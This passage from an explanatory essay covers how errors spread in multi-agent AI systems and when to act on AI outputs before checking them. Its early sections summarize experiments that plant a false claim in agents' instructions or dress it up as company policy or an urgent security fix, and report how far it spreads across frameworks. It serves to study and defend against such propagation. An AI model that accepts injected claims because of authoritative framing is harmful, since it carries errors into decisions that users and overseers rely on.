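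The experiment's main limit is that Xie and colleagues put the error in the first agent's standing instructions, which the agent is built to follow. A mistake that an agent makes while working doesn't have the same authority. The results therefore show what happens after the first agent has fully accepted an error, but they provide little evidence of how often an agent fully accepts an ordinary mistake.

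Another of their experiments introduced the false claim through an ordinary message. Without any special framing, the claim seldom reached the final product, except in MetaGPT on mathematics problems, where it did so in 46.7% of runs. When the researchers presented the same kind of claim as company policy or as an urgent security fix, it reached the final product in 77% to 100% of runs in five frameworks, depending on the task and the framing. In CrewAI it did so in only 32% to 52% of runs, although every CrewAI agent had adopted the error when it was in the instructions.

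A genuine AI mistake probably falls between these cases, because the agent responsible for that part of the work states it confidently but doesn't present it as company policy. The comparison suggests that an error's wording can matter as much as the shape of the network.

How far an error spreads also depends on where it starts. In the two frameworks with a coordinator, an error that began with the coordinator reached every agent. When it began with a worker, the infection rate was 9.7% in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI. A worker's error spreads only if the coordinator accepts it, so the coordinator can block it.

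Xie and colleagues also argue that an error becomes harder to correct as the work proceeds, because later documents build on it. This is plausible, but their measurement does not establish it. They counted the rounds of contaminated work that had accumulated before a correction, which came to 1.0 when the correction was made at step 2, 2.9 at step 4 and 3.9 at step 6. More contaminated work will always have accumulated before a later correction, even if the agents accept that correction just as readily as an earlier one. The figures do show how much work somebody would have to re-examine.

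### When later agents correct earlier ones

Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, found that errors tended to shrink as they passed from agent to agent. They did not plant any errors in their main experiment. In 500 runs, chains of two or three language models wrote about ten subjects, from photosynthesis to the Roman Empire, and each model received the question and everything the earlier models had written. The researchers split every answer into single claims, compared the claims with reference facts and had a language model judge them. They combined the results into a hallucination score between 0 and 1, with higher scores meaning more unsupported content.

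In chains of three, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last. In chains of two, it fell from 0.413 to 0.345. The researchers also matched claims in one answer with claims in the next to see what became of them:

| What happened to the claim | First to second agent | Second to third agent | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected | 31.8% | 38.6% | 35.2% |
| Kept as it was | 24.7% | 17.9% | 21.3% |
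| Weakened | 18.5% | 20.4% | 19.4% |
| Deleted | 10.6% | 12.1% | 11.4% |
| Amplified | 8.9% | 5.6% | 7.3% |
| Overcorrected (a true claim distorted or removed) | 3.4% | 4.1% | 3.8% |
| Changed into another claim | 2.1% | 1.3% | 1.6% |

More than half of the claims were corrected or weakened, and few were amplified. But more than a fifth passed to the next agent with their errors intact.

The hallucination score fell, but so did factual accuracy, which measures agreement with the reference facts. Accuracy went from 0.789 to 0.769 over the three agents, while a single model working alone scored 0.792. Deletion and overcorrection partly explain why both measures fell, since an agent that cuts a doubtful passage may remove true statements along with false ones. A user who wants few unsupported claims might prefer the last agent's answer, but one who wants as many correct facts as possible would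 have done slightly better with the single model.

The decline in the score may also be partly due to the choice of models. The main experiment apparently always used GPT-5.3 first, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA-3-70B third, because GPT-5.3's overall published score equals the average for first agents to six decimal places, and LLaMA's equals the score for third agents. If LLaMA generally makes fewer unsupported claims, the score would fall at the third position even if LLaMA corrected nothing. In a comparison of different orders, though, GPT-5.3 scored about 0.42 when it wrote first but 0.33 or 0.34 when it wrote last, which suggests that reading the earlier answers also helped.

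Errors shrank in the chains that Jamshidi and colleagues studied, but a single planted notice took over almost every team that Xie and colleagues tested. The difference is probably due partly to the later agents' training. Models are trained on a great deal of text about photosynthesis, so they can recognize a false claim about it without any help from the earlier answer. Their training doesn't cover whether a company moved a data source last month. The agents in Jamshidi and colleagues' chains were also asked to improve an existing answer, while agents in a software team mostly build on what they receive.

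If this explanation is right, errors about common knowledge have a fair chance of being caught along the way, but errors about particulars, such as an account number, a patient's dose or the terms of a contract, will mostly persist until somebody checks the original document. Businesses use AI systems largely for particulars, so the planted-notice experiment may be the better guide for them. Neither experiment tests this explanation directly, because the two also differ in their tasks, models and measures.

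### Predicting how far an error will travel

A developer would like to know before deployment which arrangement of agents spreads errors most. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) try to predict this from the behavior of the individual agents. They call their method Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents (REPA).

They run the same task twice, once normally and once with an error inserted, and compare what each agent receives and produces in the two runs. A language model scores the differences for four kinds of error: false facts, hallucinations, departures from the source and irrelevant content. REPA then estimates two relations for each agent v:

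xᵥ(in) = Aᵥ × fᵥ

xᵥ(out) = Mᵥ × xᵥ(in)

Here fᵥ lists the inserted error and the differences in the messages that reach the agent. The matrix Aᵥ describes how these combine into a difference in the agent's input, and Mᵥ describes how much of that difference appears in the agent's output, including any shift from one kind of error to another. REPA predicts the effect on the final answer by multiplying the relations along each route from the inserted error to that answer, then adding the products.

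When there is only one kind of error, REPA multiplies the shares passed on along each route and adds up the results. If the first agent passes on 80% of a difference and the second passes on half of what it receives, 40% of the difference reaches the final answer by that route. If another route delivers 20%, the predicted difference in the final answer is 60% of the original. Because REPA adds up only the routes that exist in a finite run, it can handle a one-way chain, which is a problem for the growth condition.

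Yu and colleagues tested the predictions on questions not used for fitting, with three Qwen models and six arrangements of agents. They measured success by rank correlation, which is 1 when the predictions put the test conditions in exactly the observed order, from least to most affected. REPA averaged 0.84, while direct regression, which relates the inserted error to the final difference without accounting for the agents in between, averaged 0.47. Knowing how each agent responds evidently makes the ranking much more accurate.

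REPA was much less successful at predicting how large the effect would be. Its average error was between 0.22 and 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.25 or 0.26 for direct regression. The rank correlation also varied across ten subject areas, from 0.50 to 0.93. A developer could reasonably use such a method to choose between two designs, but not to promise a client that errors will stay below some level. The scoring is also open to doubt, because the model that scored the differences was given details of the inserted error and told to ignore them. REPA cannot find an unknown error in live work, because it requires information about where the error entered and how large it was.

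Yu and colleagues also tried to trace a fault back to its source. They switched off one agent so that it produced only a placeholder. REPA identified that agent in 77% of cases, compared with 43% for picking the agent whose output had changed most. But a placeholder is easier to recognize than a wrong digit, so the success rate for realistic errors may well be lower.

For someone designing a system of several AI agents, the study's most useful finding may be that errors in shared inputs reduce accuracy far more than errors in one agent's input. Researchers inserted factual errors either into material that all agents received or into the input of a single agent, and measured how often the final answer was correct. An error in the shared material reduced accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, while an error in a single agent's input reduced it by only about 2 to 4 points.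 In one arrangement where the agents exchanged messages freely, the shared error cut accuracy from 38% to 8%.

Adding agents gives little protection against an error in a source they all share. Several agents can outvote one that has misread a document, but if the document itself is wrong and they have all read it, they are likely to agree on the same wrong answer. This is another form of the clustering in the chain calculation.

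The small loss from an error at a single agent is compatible with the 100% adoption that Xie and colleagues found, because the two experiments measured different things. An agent can adopt a false claim that has no bearing on the final answer. For example, it might put the wrong founding date for a supplier in a report but still pay the right account. Adoption shows how far an error has spread, but finding out whether it did harm requires checking the resulting decision.

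### Errors that outlast their first use

The experiments end when the agents deliver their answer. In practice, people and programs often save outputs and may reuse them long after the task is over. For instance, an agent with a memory may record a supplier's account number after processing an invoice. If it does not mark the number as unverified, it has no reason to doubt the number when it reads the note a month later.

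A correction also has to reach every copy of the error. If the clerk recovers the first payment but leaves the misread number in the file of a supplier that invoices monthly, 12 more wrong payments can follow within a year, even if the AI system makes no further errors.

In shared records, copying can also make an error look confirmed. Suppose an AI system summarizes a patient's history and wrongly lists a penicillin allergy. A doctor copies the allergy into a referral, and a hospital then copies it into its own file. A second doctor now finds the allergy in three documents that look like separate sources. She can discover that it came from one unverified summary only if the documents record where they got the information.

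Errors spread through the scientific literature in a similar way. A systematic review gathers the trials of a treatment and often combines their results into one estimate, which doctors may then use in a guideline. Suppose four trials of equal weight report that a treatment reduces the risk of a complication by 1, 2, 3 and 14 percentage points, giving a combined estimate of 5 points. If the journal retracts the last trial as unsound, the estimate from the other three is only 2 points. But the retraction doesn't change the published review or the guideline. Somebody has to notice that the review used the trial, recalculate the estimate and decide whether the recommendation still holds.

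This resembles a cascading abort that nobody can carry out. The journal can withdraw the trial but not a review published by another journal, and patients have already received the treatment. The same difficulty will arise if mathematicians build on an AI-written theorem before anyone has checked it. OpenAI could withdraw the dependent manuscripts within a day because it had published all three itself.

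Training data can carry an error into decisions that have no visible connection with the original output. For example, if a software defect is found only after the usual 90-day wait, a defect predictor may already have been trained to treat similar changes as harmless. Correcting the label doesn't correct the predictor until someone retrains it, and the predictions that the wrong label influenced are hard to identify.

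The loop closes when developers train a new version of a system on the outputs of the old one. Suppose that each version makes fresh errors in 1% of its outputs and also repeats a share α of the errors in its training data. The error rate then follows

e(next) = 1% + α × e

and settles at 1% / (1 − α) for any α below 1. If the new version repeats half of the old errors, the rate levels off at 2%. If it repeats 90% of them, the rate climbs to 10%, although no version makes more fresh errors than the first. Jamshidi and colleagues describe their chains of agents with an equation of the same form, where α below 1 likewise means that an error fades as it is passed on.

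Checking the outputs before training on them lowers α, the share of old errors that the new version repeats. If a check removes 80% of the wrong records, α falls from 90% to about 18%, and the error rate settles near 1.2% instead of 10%. This assumes that the check is equally good at finding every kind of error. If it finds most kinds but always misses one, such as a misreading caused by a particular invoice layout, α stays at 90% for that kind, which persists from version to version while the others fade. A checking program trained on the same records is especially likely to miss such errors, because it has learned the misreading as the correct answer.

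## When acting before the check is justified

Errors can spread far, but waiting to check every output can also do harm. A supplier may withdraw a discount, or a patient may get sicker, before the check is finished. The choice depends on whether acting early would do more harm, on average, than waiting.

### Weighing an error against a delay

Suppose a firm checks every output sooner or later, and the check is always right. The firm pays for the check in either case, so its price doesn't affect the decision to act early or wait. Five other quantities do:

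- p is the chance that the output is wrong.
- L is the loss from acting on a wrong output if the firm recovers nothing.
- s is the share of L that the firm can recover once the check returns.
- U is the cost of undoing the action.
- D is the cost of waiting.

Acting early on a wrong output costs (1 − s) × L + U, and acting early on a right one costs nothing. Early action is therefore cheaper on average if

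p × [(1 − s) × L + U] < D

This rule is simple arithmetic, not a published result, and the figures here are invented. Suppose the firm misreads 1% of invoices, each invoice is for €10,000, recalling a payment costs €200, and waiting for the clerk loses a €20 discount. If the firm recovers 90% of a misdirected payment on average, paying early costs 0.01 × (0.1 × 10,000 + 200) = €12 per invoice. This is less than the €20 discount, so the firm should pay at once. If the firm can't recover any of the money, and so doesn't spend €200 on a recall, paying early costs 0.01 × 10,000 = €100 per invoice and the firm should wait.

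With the other figures unchanged, early payment stops being worthwhile once the error rate exceeds about 1.7% or the recoverable share falls below 82%. Raising the recoverable share from 90% to 95% cuts the cost of early payment from €12 to €7, as would reducing the error rate from 1% to about 0.6%.

The rule slightly overstates the benefit of acting early. When the firm misreads an invoice, the real supplier gets its money late whether or not the firm paid early, so the firm loses the discount either way. Early payment saves D only if the output is correct, so the right-hand side should strictly be (1 − p) × D, or €19.80. This correction hardly matters at an error rate of 1%, but it would at 30%.

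The check is still valuable after an early payment, because the firm cannot recover money it doesn't know it has lost. Without the check, an early payment would cost €100 on average instead of €12, so the firm should be willing to pay up to €88 per invoice for the check.

### When the loss grows with the lag

Suppose each day of lag adds €200 to the damage from a misreading, because other payments and records come to rely on it. The average cost of paying early is then €12 plus €2 for each day of lag. That is €16 with a two-day lag, and with a four-day lag it equals the €20 cost of waiting.

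A backlog can take a firm past this point without anyone deciding to pass it. If 1,000 invoices arrive each day and the clerk can check only 800, a payment made on the sixteenth day waits four days for its check. From then on the firm should stop paying invoices before the clerk checks them, even though the AI system is as accurate as it was on the first day.

The four-day limit applies if waiting costs €20 however long it lasts, as with a discount that the firm either gets or loses. If the supplier instead charges €10 for each day of delay, early payment is cheaper whenever the lag exceeds a day and a half. But the loss from an error that feeds into other outputs can grow faster than a daily charge. If the unrecovered €1,000 grows by a factor of 1.5 a day, waiting is cheaper at every lag. With a two-day lag, for example, paying early costs about €24.50 and waiting costs €20.

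### Treating a patient before the test result

Doctors faced this choice long before AI. *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease. If the probability is below the lower "testing threshold", the doctor should neither test nor treat. If it is above the upper "test-treatment threshold", she should treat without testing. If it is between the two, she should test and use the result to decide whether to treat.

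To see where the thresholds come from, start without a test. Let B be the benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and H the harm of treating one who doesn't. If P is the probability of disease, treatment makes sense when P × B exceeds (1 − P) × H, which means that P must exceed

H / (B + H)

If the benefit of treating a sick patient is nine times the harm of treating a healthy one, the doctor should treat at any probability of disease above 10%. Suppose she also has a harmless test that gives the right result for 90% of sick patients and 90% of healthy ones. The test is useful only if the probability of disease is between about 1.2% and 50%. Below that range she should not treat, because even a positive result leaves the probability under 10%, and above it she should treat, because even a negative result leaves it over 10%. If the test itself does a tenth as much harm as an unnecessary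 treatment, the range shrinks to about 2.4% to 44%.

The same formula also gives the rule for invoices. Paying early gains €20 if the reading is right and costs €1,200 if it is wrong, so the firm should be at least 98.4% sure of the reading (1,200 / 1,220). The doctor needs to be only 10% sure because an unnecessary treatment does little harm compared with a missed one.

When doctors suspect bacterial meningitis, they normally start antibiotics before the laboratory has identified the bacteria, because a delay of hours can be fatal and a few unneeded doses usually do limited harm. They can stop or change the drug when the result arrives. This is early reliance with a very large D and fairly little harm from being wrong.

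Preliminary readings of scans are a closer parallel to AI outputs. In many hospitals a trainee radiologist reads an urgent scan at night, the emergency doctor acts on that reading, and a specialist gives the final one in the morning. In the rule, p should include only disagreements between the two readings that would change the patient's treatment. An overlooked old rib fracture, for example, may not affect what the doctor does that night. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the readings differ in 20 of 1,000 scans, but only five of the differences would change the treatment. Then p is 0.5% rather than 2%.

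The direction of the error also matters. If the trainee misses a small fracture and the patient goes home, the hospital can phone the patient in the morning, but if the trainee sees a bleed that isn't there and a surgeon operates, the final reading comes too late to prevent the operation. A hospital may therefore reasonably act on a preliminary reading to send a patient home, but ask for a second opinion before surgery.

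A threshold also depends on what counts as a positive result. In *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making*, Mungan criticizes the standard model for treating a test's accuracy as fixed. Many tests return a number, and the best cut-off for calling it positive depends on how likely the disease was before the test. Ignoring this makes tests seem less useful than they are, so doctors order too few. The same could happen with checks on AI outputs. A firm that treats every "close match" from a bank's name check as a pass may conclude that the check is nearly useless for large payments, when it could have held the large payments with close matches for review.

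### What a check is worth

A medical test that cannot change the treatment is worthless, however much the doctor learns from it. This is a central idea in the theory of the value of information, which the engineer Ronald Howard set out in 1966. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply it to AI agents that act on information stored in earlier sessions in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* They show that a check doesn't lower the average loss from an action the agent will take anyway, because good results lower the estimated risk, bad results raise it, and on average the changes cancel exactly. An agent that valued checks by how much they reduced the expected loss of a fixed action would therefore never find one worth running.

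Suppose the invoice firm can quickly test how sharp each scanned invoice is. Half the invoices are sharp, with an error rate of 0.5%, and half are slightly blurred, with an error rate of 1.5%. Both rates are below the break-even of about 1.7%, so the firm should pay all the invoices early, and the test doesn't help with this decision. Now suppose the test instead identifies a tenth of the invoices, with an error rate of 8.2%, leaving 0.2% for the rest. The average error rate is still 1%, but if the firm holds back only the risky tenth, its average cost per invoice falls from €12 to about €4.

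The same reasoning shows how much the firm should pay for a faster check. If the firm would otherwise pay early, an instant and perfect check would save it €12 per invoice. If no money were recoverable, the firm would otherwise wait and lose the €20 discount, which the instant check would save. Both amounts are far below the €100 that an unchecked, unrecoverable payment costs on average, because the firm already has a cheaper way to avoid that loss.

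### Choices that nobody can reverse

Economists studied a similar problem when they asked whether to develop wild land. Arrow and Fisher (1974) showed in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* that the chance to learn more makes it valuable to put off an irreversible choice. Fisher (1997) restates their argument with two periods in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*. In the first period, an owner can preserve or develop a piece of land. If she develops it, she cannot undo it, but if she preserves it, she can choose again in the second period, when she knows what each use is worth.

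Suppose development brings €3 million in the first period and €10 million in the second. Preservation brings nothing in the first period. In the second, it has a 30% chance of bringing €30 million and otherwise brings nothing, for an average of €9 million.

| Plan | Average value |
|---|---|
| Develop now | 3 + 10 = €13 million |
| Preserve now, then choose using today's averages | €10 million |
| Preserve now, then choose after learning the values | 0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 10 = €16 million |

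An analyst who works only with today's averages will recommend development, because €13 million is more than €10 million. One who takes the coming information into account will recommend preservation. The €6 million difference between the last two plans is the option value. In general it is

E[max(preserve, develop)] − max(E[preserve], E[develop])

where E stands for the average over everything that might turn out to be true. It can never be negative, since an owner who learns more can still make the choice she would have made without learning. As Fisher notes, it doesn't depend on a dislike of risk. An owner who cares only about the average should still keep the land as it is.

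Fisher also compares this with the theory of business investment, where economists describe the option to postpone a project as valuable in itself, and shows that the two theories are mathematically equivalent. Postponing is valuable only if the investor will learn something in the meantime, and the information is valuable only if she can still act on it. The definition of early reliance uses the same two conditions.

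If an AI agent is about to delete a folder that has no backup, s is zero and this argument for waiting applies in full. The argument applies only weakly if the agent is about to move the folder, because somebody can move it back.

However, option value does not always favor waiting. In the land example, only development is permanent, but a delay can also have permanent effects. The OECD points out in its account of cost–benefit analysis that lost benefits and the costs of a policy can both be irreversible. A doctor who waits for a meningitis test result can still decide not to give antibiotics, but the patient may die in the meantime. An agent considering an irreversible action should therefore also consider whether waiting would close off something more important.

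### Starting engineering work on preliminary information

Engineers often start a task before they have the final figures from an earlier one. *A Model-Based Framework to Overlap Product Development Activities* (Krishnan, Eppinger and Whitney, 1997) works out when different kinds of overlap are appropriate, and rejects the common advice to overlap tasks as much as possible. It illustrates the framework with the development of pagers and car doors.

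*Strategies for overlapping dependent design activities* (Bogus, Molenaar and Diekmann, 2006) summarizes the framework's recommendations, which depend on how quickly the early information approaches its final form and how much rework a change causes in the later task.

| | A change causes little rework | A change causes much rework |
|---|---|---|
| **Information settles quickly** | Start on preliminary information and finalize it early | Finalize the information early, then start |
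| **Information settles slowly** | Start on preliminary information and keep updating it | Split the tasks into smaller parts if possible, since overlap is least likely to help |

The two dimensions correspond roughly to p, the chance that the information will change, and to how much rework a wrong start would cause. A slightly wrong AI-written summary causes little rework if a team only uses it to prepare for a meeting, while an error in an AI-written database design can cause a great deal if five programmers build on it for a week.

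Engineers can also change the later task so that an error matters less. Bogus and colleagues identify eight ways to make overlap easier, based on interviews with 16 design professionals and earlier research. One is overdesign. Road engineers who don't yet know how much rainwater a drain must carry can choose a larger pipe than they expect to need. They pay more for the pipe but can start sooner. If the larger pipe is still too small, the redesign uses up all the time they saved.

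*Measuring the Effectiveness of Overlapping Development Activities* (Terwiesch and Loch, 1999) tested the general idea of starting one activity before the previous one is finished, using data from 140 completed projects in the electronics industry. Overlap shortened projects more where the organization could resolve uncertainty early. This agrees with the rule, which favors early action when the remaining chance of error is small.

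Starting early can even delay the whole project. In *Overlapping in Distributed Product Development*, Lin simulated a mobile phone project in which a company in Shanghai designed the parts and a supplier in Shenzhen, more than 1,000 kilometers away, made the molds. In the model, the more molding work the supplier has completed, the more of it each design correction spoils. The two companies must also agree on the changes before the rework can start.

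The best starting date depended on how long this coordination took. If coordinating a full set of changes took less than 15 days, the mold makers did best to start as soon as they had preliminary drawings. If it took 25 days, they did best to wait until day 16, because starting earlier increased both the rework and the total time. Lin took the figures from interviews about a single project, so the dates mean little for other companies. But they show that acting early may not save all of D. If correcting a mistake holds up the work for longer than the check would have, the firm should count that delay in U.

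A firm's existing procedures may not help it start work early. *Framework for releasing preliminary information in product development* argues that companies' usual procedures for releasing and changing documents are designed to avoid risk, so they suit preliminary documents poorly.

### Proceeding, checking or declining

The act-early rule assumes that a perfect check is coming anyway. But an AI agent often has to decide whether to run a fallible check at all, and it may also decline to act. Wang and colleagues give the example of an agent that remembers a customer's address from 60 days ago. The agent can reasonably send ordinary printed documents there without checking. It should confirm the address before shipping something valuable because the stakes are higher, even though the memory is just as reliable.

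Their Proposition 1 describes how the best choice changes as the stakes rise. Let θ (theta) be the loss from acting on a false memory, and κ (kappa) the cost of declining. A check costs c and gives the right answer with probability r, whether the memory is true or false. The average costs of the three choices are:

- Proceeding costs p × θ.
- Declining costs κ.
- Checking, then proceeding if the check confirms the memory and declining if it doesn't, costs c + p × (1 − r) × θ + [(1 − p) × (1 − r) + p × r] × κ.

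The middle term in the last formula covers the case where the memory is false but the check confirms it. The quantity in square brackets is the probability that the check contradicts the memory, rightly or wrongly, in which case the agent declines.

If p = 0.1, r = 0.9, c = 0.1 and κ = 1, the expected loss is 0.1 × θ for proceeding, 1 for declining and 0.28 + 0.01 × θ for checking. Checking has a lower expected loss than proceeding when θ exceeds 0.28 / 0.09, or about 3.1, and a higher one than declining when θ exceeds 0.72 / 0.01 = 72. The agent should therefore proceed without a check when the stakes are below 3.1, check when they are between 3.1 and 72, and decline without checking above 72.

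The check is not worthwhile at the highest stakes, because a memory it confirms still has a 1.2% chance of being false. At stakes of 82, the expected loss from that risk equals the loss from declining, so even a favorable result cannot make proceeding the better choice. Between 72 and 82, a favorable result could still change the decision, but the gain is too small to justify the check.

A better or cheaper check widens the range in which checking makes sense:

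| Reliability of the check | Cost of the check | Proceed if stakes are below | Decline if stakes are above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1 | 3.1 | 72 |
| 90% | 0.5 | 7.6 | 32 |
| 99% | 0.1 | 2.1 | 792 |
| 100% | 0.1 | 2.0 | No limit |

A 90% reliable check is never worth running if it costs more than 0.72. Increasing the reliability to 99% barely changes the lower threshold but raises the upper one elevenfold. For high-stakes actions, a firm therefore gains much more from a reliable check than from a cheap one. An agent with only a poor check should decline the action and leave it to somebody with a better one.

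### A gate that decides what to check

Wang and colleagues built this reasoning into AMV-Guard (AMV stands for "action-conditioned memory verification"), a program that sits between an agent's plan and its actions. Before an action with outside consequences, it lists the facts the action depends on and estimates the chance that each stored fact is wrong. It then finds a check worth running, runs it, updates its estimates, and repeats until no further check is worthwhile. At that point it either allows the action or declines it. If a check shows that a needed fact is almost certainly false, it returns the action to the agent for a new plan.

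Sometimes two checks are worth running together even though neither is worth running alone. For example, if sending a message requires both a correct phone number and a working connection, confirming one may still leave too much risk from the other. AMV-Guard therefore looks two checks ahead when no single check is worthwhile. In trials on development data, this raised the share of safe actions it allowed from 17% to 100%.

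The main test used ToolSandbox, a simulated environment in which agents send messages and change device settings. The researchers let an agent store facts, then changed the environment in some cases so that those facts were out of date, and recorded the agent's next action. They ran 640 test cases three times and excluded 40 cases from the harm figures because the agent had chosen the wrong action in the first place.

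| Policy | Cases in which a harmful action went ahead | Average cost of checks | Cases in which an approved action went ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always proceed | 66.7% | 0 | 100% |
| Always check | 23.7% | 1.98 | 62.7% |
| Choose the checks in advance | 0% | 1.84 | 38.8% |
| AMV-Guard | 0% | 1.22 | 44.2% |

AMV-Guard let an approved action proceed in only 44.2% of cases. This low share reflects the unusually large number of harmful actions in the test more than needless refusals. Two thirds of the original actions were harmful, and AMV-Guard allowed every one of the safe third. The share is higher than a third because some agents later proposed a safe new plan. In another 31.8% of cases, the agent finished without an approved action, for instance because it found that the task was already complete.

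Checking everything did worse than checking selectively. The policy that always checked still let harmful actions through in 23.7% of cases, because it relied on fallible checks without assessing whether the remaining risk was acceptable. Checking an agent's facts also cannot prevent it from misunderstanding its task. When the researchers included the cases in which the agent had chosen the wrong action, harm occurred in 7% of all AMV-Guard runs.

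The results were weaker in AppWorld, a simulated set of apps, where the researchers applied only the core of the method. AMV-Guard blocked nearly 30% of the safe actions there. Compared with always proceeding, it reduced the share of runs with harm from 19.5% to 10%, but it also reduced the share of successful tasks from 35.5% to 28%. It avoided 9.5 harmful runs for every 7.5 successes it lost. Leaving aside the resources the checks use, this is a good trade if the harm from a harmful run is more than about four fifths as large as the benefit of a success. The estimate is rough because there were only 100 tasks and a run can be both successful and harmful.

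### When nobody knows the chance of error

All these calculations need a value for p, which a user of a new AI system may not know. The system's own confidence can be a poor substitute. When Wang and colleagues gave AMV-Guard the raw confidence scores, it did no better than a policy of always proceeding. It ran no checks, let 99% of actions proceed, and allowed harm in 66% of cases.

The researchers then calibrated the estimates, adjusting them to match how often similar facts had turned out to be wrong. With a tenth of the data, harm fell to 3.4% of cases, though AMV-Guard blocked 14% of the safe actions. With half the data, there was no measured harm and AMV-Guard allowed every safe action. Even a modest record of past errors was therefore far more useful than the agent's confidence.

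The invoice firm can build such a record from its clerk's results. If she finds ten errors in a day's 1,000 invoices, the best estimate of p is 1%. At 95% confidence, though, the true rate could be as high as about 1.7%, which is the break-even rate. One more day of similar results would make early payment reasonably safe.

The firm doesn't need an exact value for p. If it thinks the rate is equally likely to be 0.5% or 1.5%, the average cost of early payment is the same €12 as at 1%, because the cost is proportional to p. But it does need future invoices to resemble past ones. A record of typed invoices gives little indication of how accurately the system will read handwritten ones.

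An estimate can also leave out something nobody thought to check. AMV-Guard can check a fact only if it has identified that the action depends on it. In a separate test with unfamiliar tools and wording, it let harmful actions through in 8% to 15% of cases. When an agent works in a new area, the user should assume that p is higher than the record suggests and start with actions that are easy to undo.

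### When one fault hits every output

The act-early rule applies to one output at a time, but the invoice firm has 2,000 unchecked payments outstanding with a two-day lag. If a software update makes the AI system read the wrong line on every invoice, all 2,000 payments could be wrong at once.

This does not change the average number of errors if p already includes such faults, but it can change what each error costs. A bank may help to recover ten misdirected payments but struggle with 2,000, many of which will be gone before anyone gets to them. Suppose that 0.9% of payments go wrong independently, and that each two-day period also has a 0.1% chance of a fault that misdirects every payment. The overall error rate is still almost exactly 1%. If the firm recovers 90% of an isolated error but only 50% in a mass fault, the average cost per payment is

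0.009 × 1,200 + 0.001 × 5,200 = €16

This is still below €20, so under the rule the firm should still pay early. Over a year of 250 working days, it saves an average of €4 on each of 250,000 payments, or €1 million in total. But it also has about a 12% chance each year of at least one mass fault, which would cost €10.4 million.

A firm that pays €2.5 billion in invoices a year could probably survive such a loss and might accept the risk. A smaller firm with the same odds might not survive a loss of the same relative size. A hospital that had acted on 2,000 wrong test results could not make up for the harm with savings from other years. When errors can occur together, a firm therefore needs to consider not only the average cost but also whether it could bear the loss if every unchecked output were wrong. If it could not, it should keep fewer unchecked outputs in use, even where the rule favors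 each of them.

Faults that affect everything are easier to catch, because a single check can reveal them. If a fault misdirected every payment and the clerk checked one new payment every hour, she would discover it after about 125 payments instead of 2,000. But she could easily miss a fault that affected only one supplier's invoices.

### When someone else bears the loss

The rule adds up costs regardless of who pays them, so the externality that Catalini and colleagues describe can reverse the decision. If nothing is recoverable and the firm bears only 15% of the €100 average loss, it will pay early to get the €20 discount, even though this leaves everyone, taken together, €80 worse off.

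Counting everyone's losses corrects the calculation, but it may not be enough to make the action acceptable. Howard argues this in *On Making Life and Death Decisions* (1980), reprinted in Howard and Matheson's *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (1984). He imagines offering someone $1,000 to take a pill that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing them. That person may reasonably accept, but in Howard's view nobody else may use the same calculation to impose the risk on them without their consent, unless they have appointed someone to decide for them.

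Howard allows some imposed risks, since forbidding them all would rule out most of ordinary life. He proposes that society set a limit based on experience. Courts could forbid anyone from imposing a greater risk, unless that person proved that insurance would cover the damages.

Waiting also imposes risks on people who have not agreed to them. A hospital that checks every AI reading of a scan before acting on it may delay treatment for patients who would have benefited from speed. This is a good reason to count the harm from delay, but it doesn't give a company the right to expose strangers to a large loss for its own profit. Acting early is easiest to justify when the same person gains from speed and bears the loss, as with a patient who agrees to start antibiotics before the laboratory result arrives.

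Someone also has to choose the rule's numbers. Wang and colleagues warn that the loss figures in a program like AMV-Guard determine whose losses count and by how much, and that a wrong figure can shift the boundary between acting and declining without anyone noticing. They recommend documenting and auditing any values set by hand. In the invoice example, an auditor would want to know whether the €10,000 loss includes the harm to the supplier when its money goes to a stranger.

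## How reliable the checks are and which outputs should get them

A real clerk misses some errors. If the invoice firm's clerk overlooks 40% of the misread account numbers, she approves four of each day's ten wrong payments, and nobody has a reason to look at them again. A firm that relies on a check therefore needs to know how often the check fails and on which outputs.

### Why people miss errors in good systems

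People tend to accept an automated recommendation even when they are able to see that it is wrong, which psychologists call automation bias. Collins's *Human-AI collaboration* describes an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters assessed résumés with AI systems of different quality. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time and effort on each résumé, followed the recommendations blindly and did not improve with practice. Those with a weaker AI, which was right 75% of the time, stayed more alert and critical and got better at working with it.

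A recruiter who is right less often than the AI would do better to defer to it. But a firm that employs someone specifically to catch the AI's errors gets nothing for its money if she defers to it.

Rare errors are also harder to notice. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites earlier research showing that human inspectors miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, and argues that verifying very accurate output can therefore take more effort. Suppose, with invented figures, that a clerk catches 90% of errors when one invoice in 20 is wrong, but only half when one in 1,000 is. Per 1,000 invoices, she misses five errors in the first case and 0.5 in the second. The AI makes fifty times fewer errors in the second case, but only ten times fewer remain after her check.

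### What it costs to keep people vigilant

A worker who almost never finds an error gets little in return for the effort of checking. According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a company must therefore pay much more for consistent oversight as its AI becomes more reliable. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call this the human–AI contracting paradox. The company may rationally respond by accepting occasional failures, delaying a better system, or preferring a worse one that keeps its staff engaged.

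Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general version. In their model, the AI is wrong with probability p. The worker chooses an effort e between 0 and 1, which costs her c(e) and lets her catch a share q(e) of the AI's errors. If the firm pays her R for each correct final output, she expects

R × [1 − p + p × q(e)] − c(e)

Her effort affects her pay only through p × q(e), which is tiny when errors are rare. Take the simple functions that Yin and colleagues use as an illustration, q(e) = e and c(e) = e²/2, and measure the cost in euros. Her best choice is then e = R × p, so the firm must pay R = 0.5/p if it wants her to catch half of the errors:

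| AI error rate | Payment per correct output |
|---|---|
| 10% | €5 |
| 1% | €50 |
| 0.1% | €500 |

The effort costs her only 12.5 cents. But at an error rate of 1%, she would collect an average of €49.50 for doing nothing and €49.75 for catching half of the errors, so the firm spends about €50 to give her a 25-cent incentive to work.

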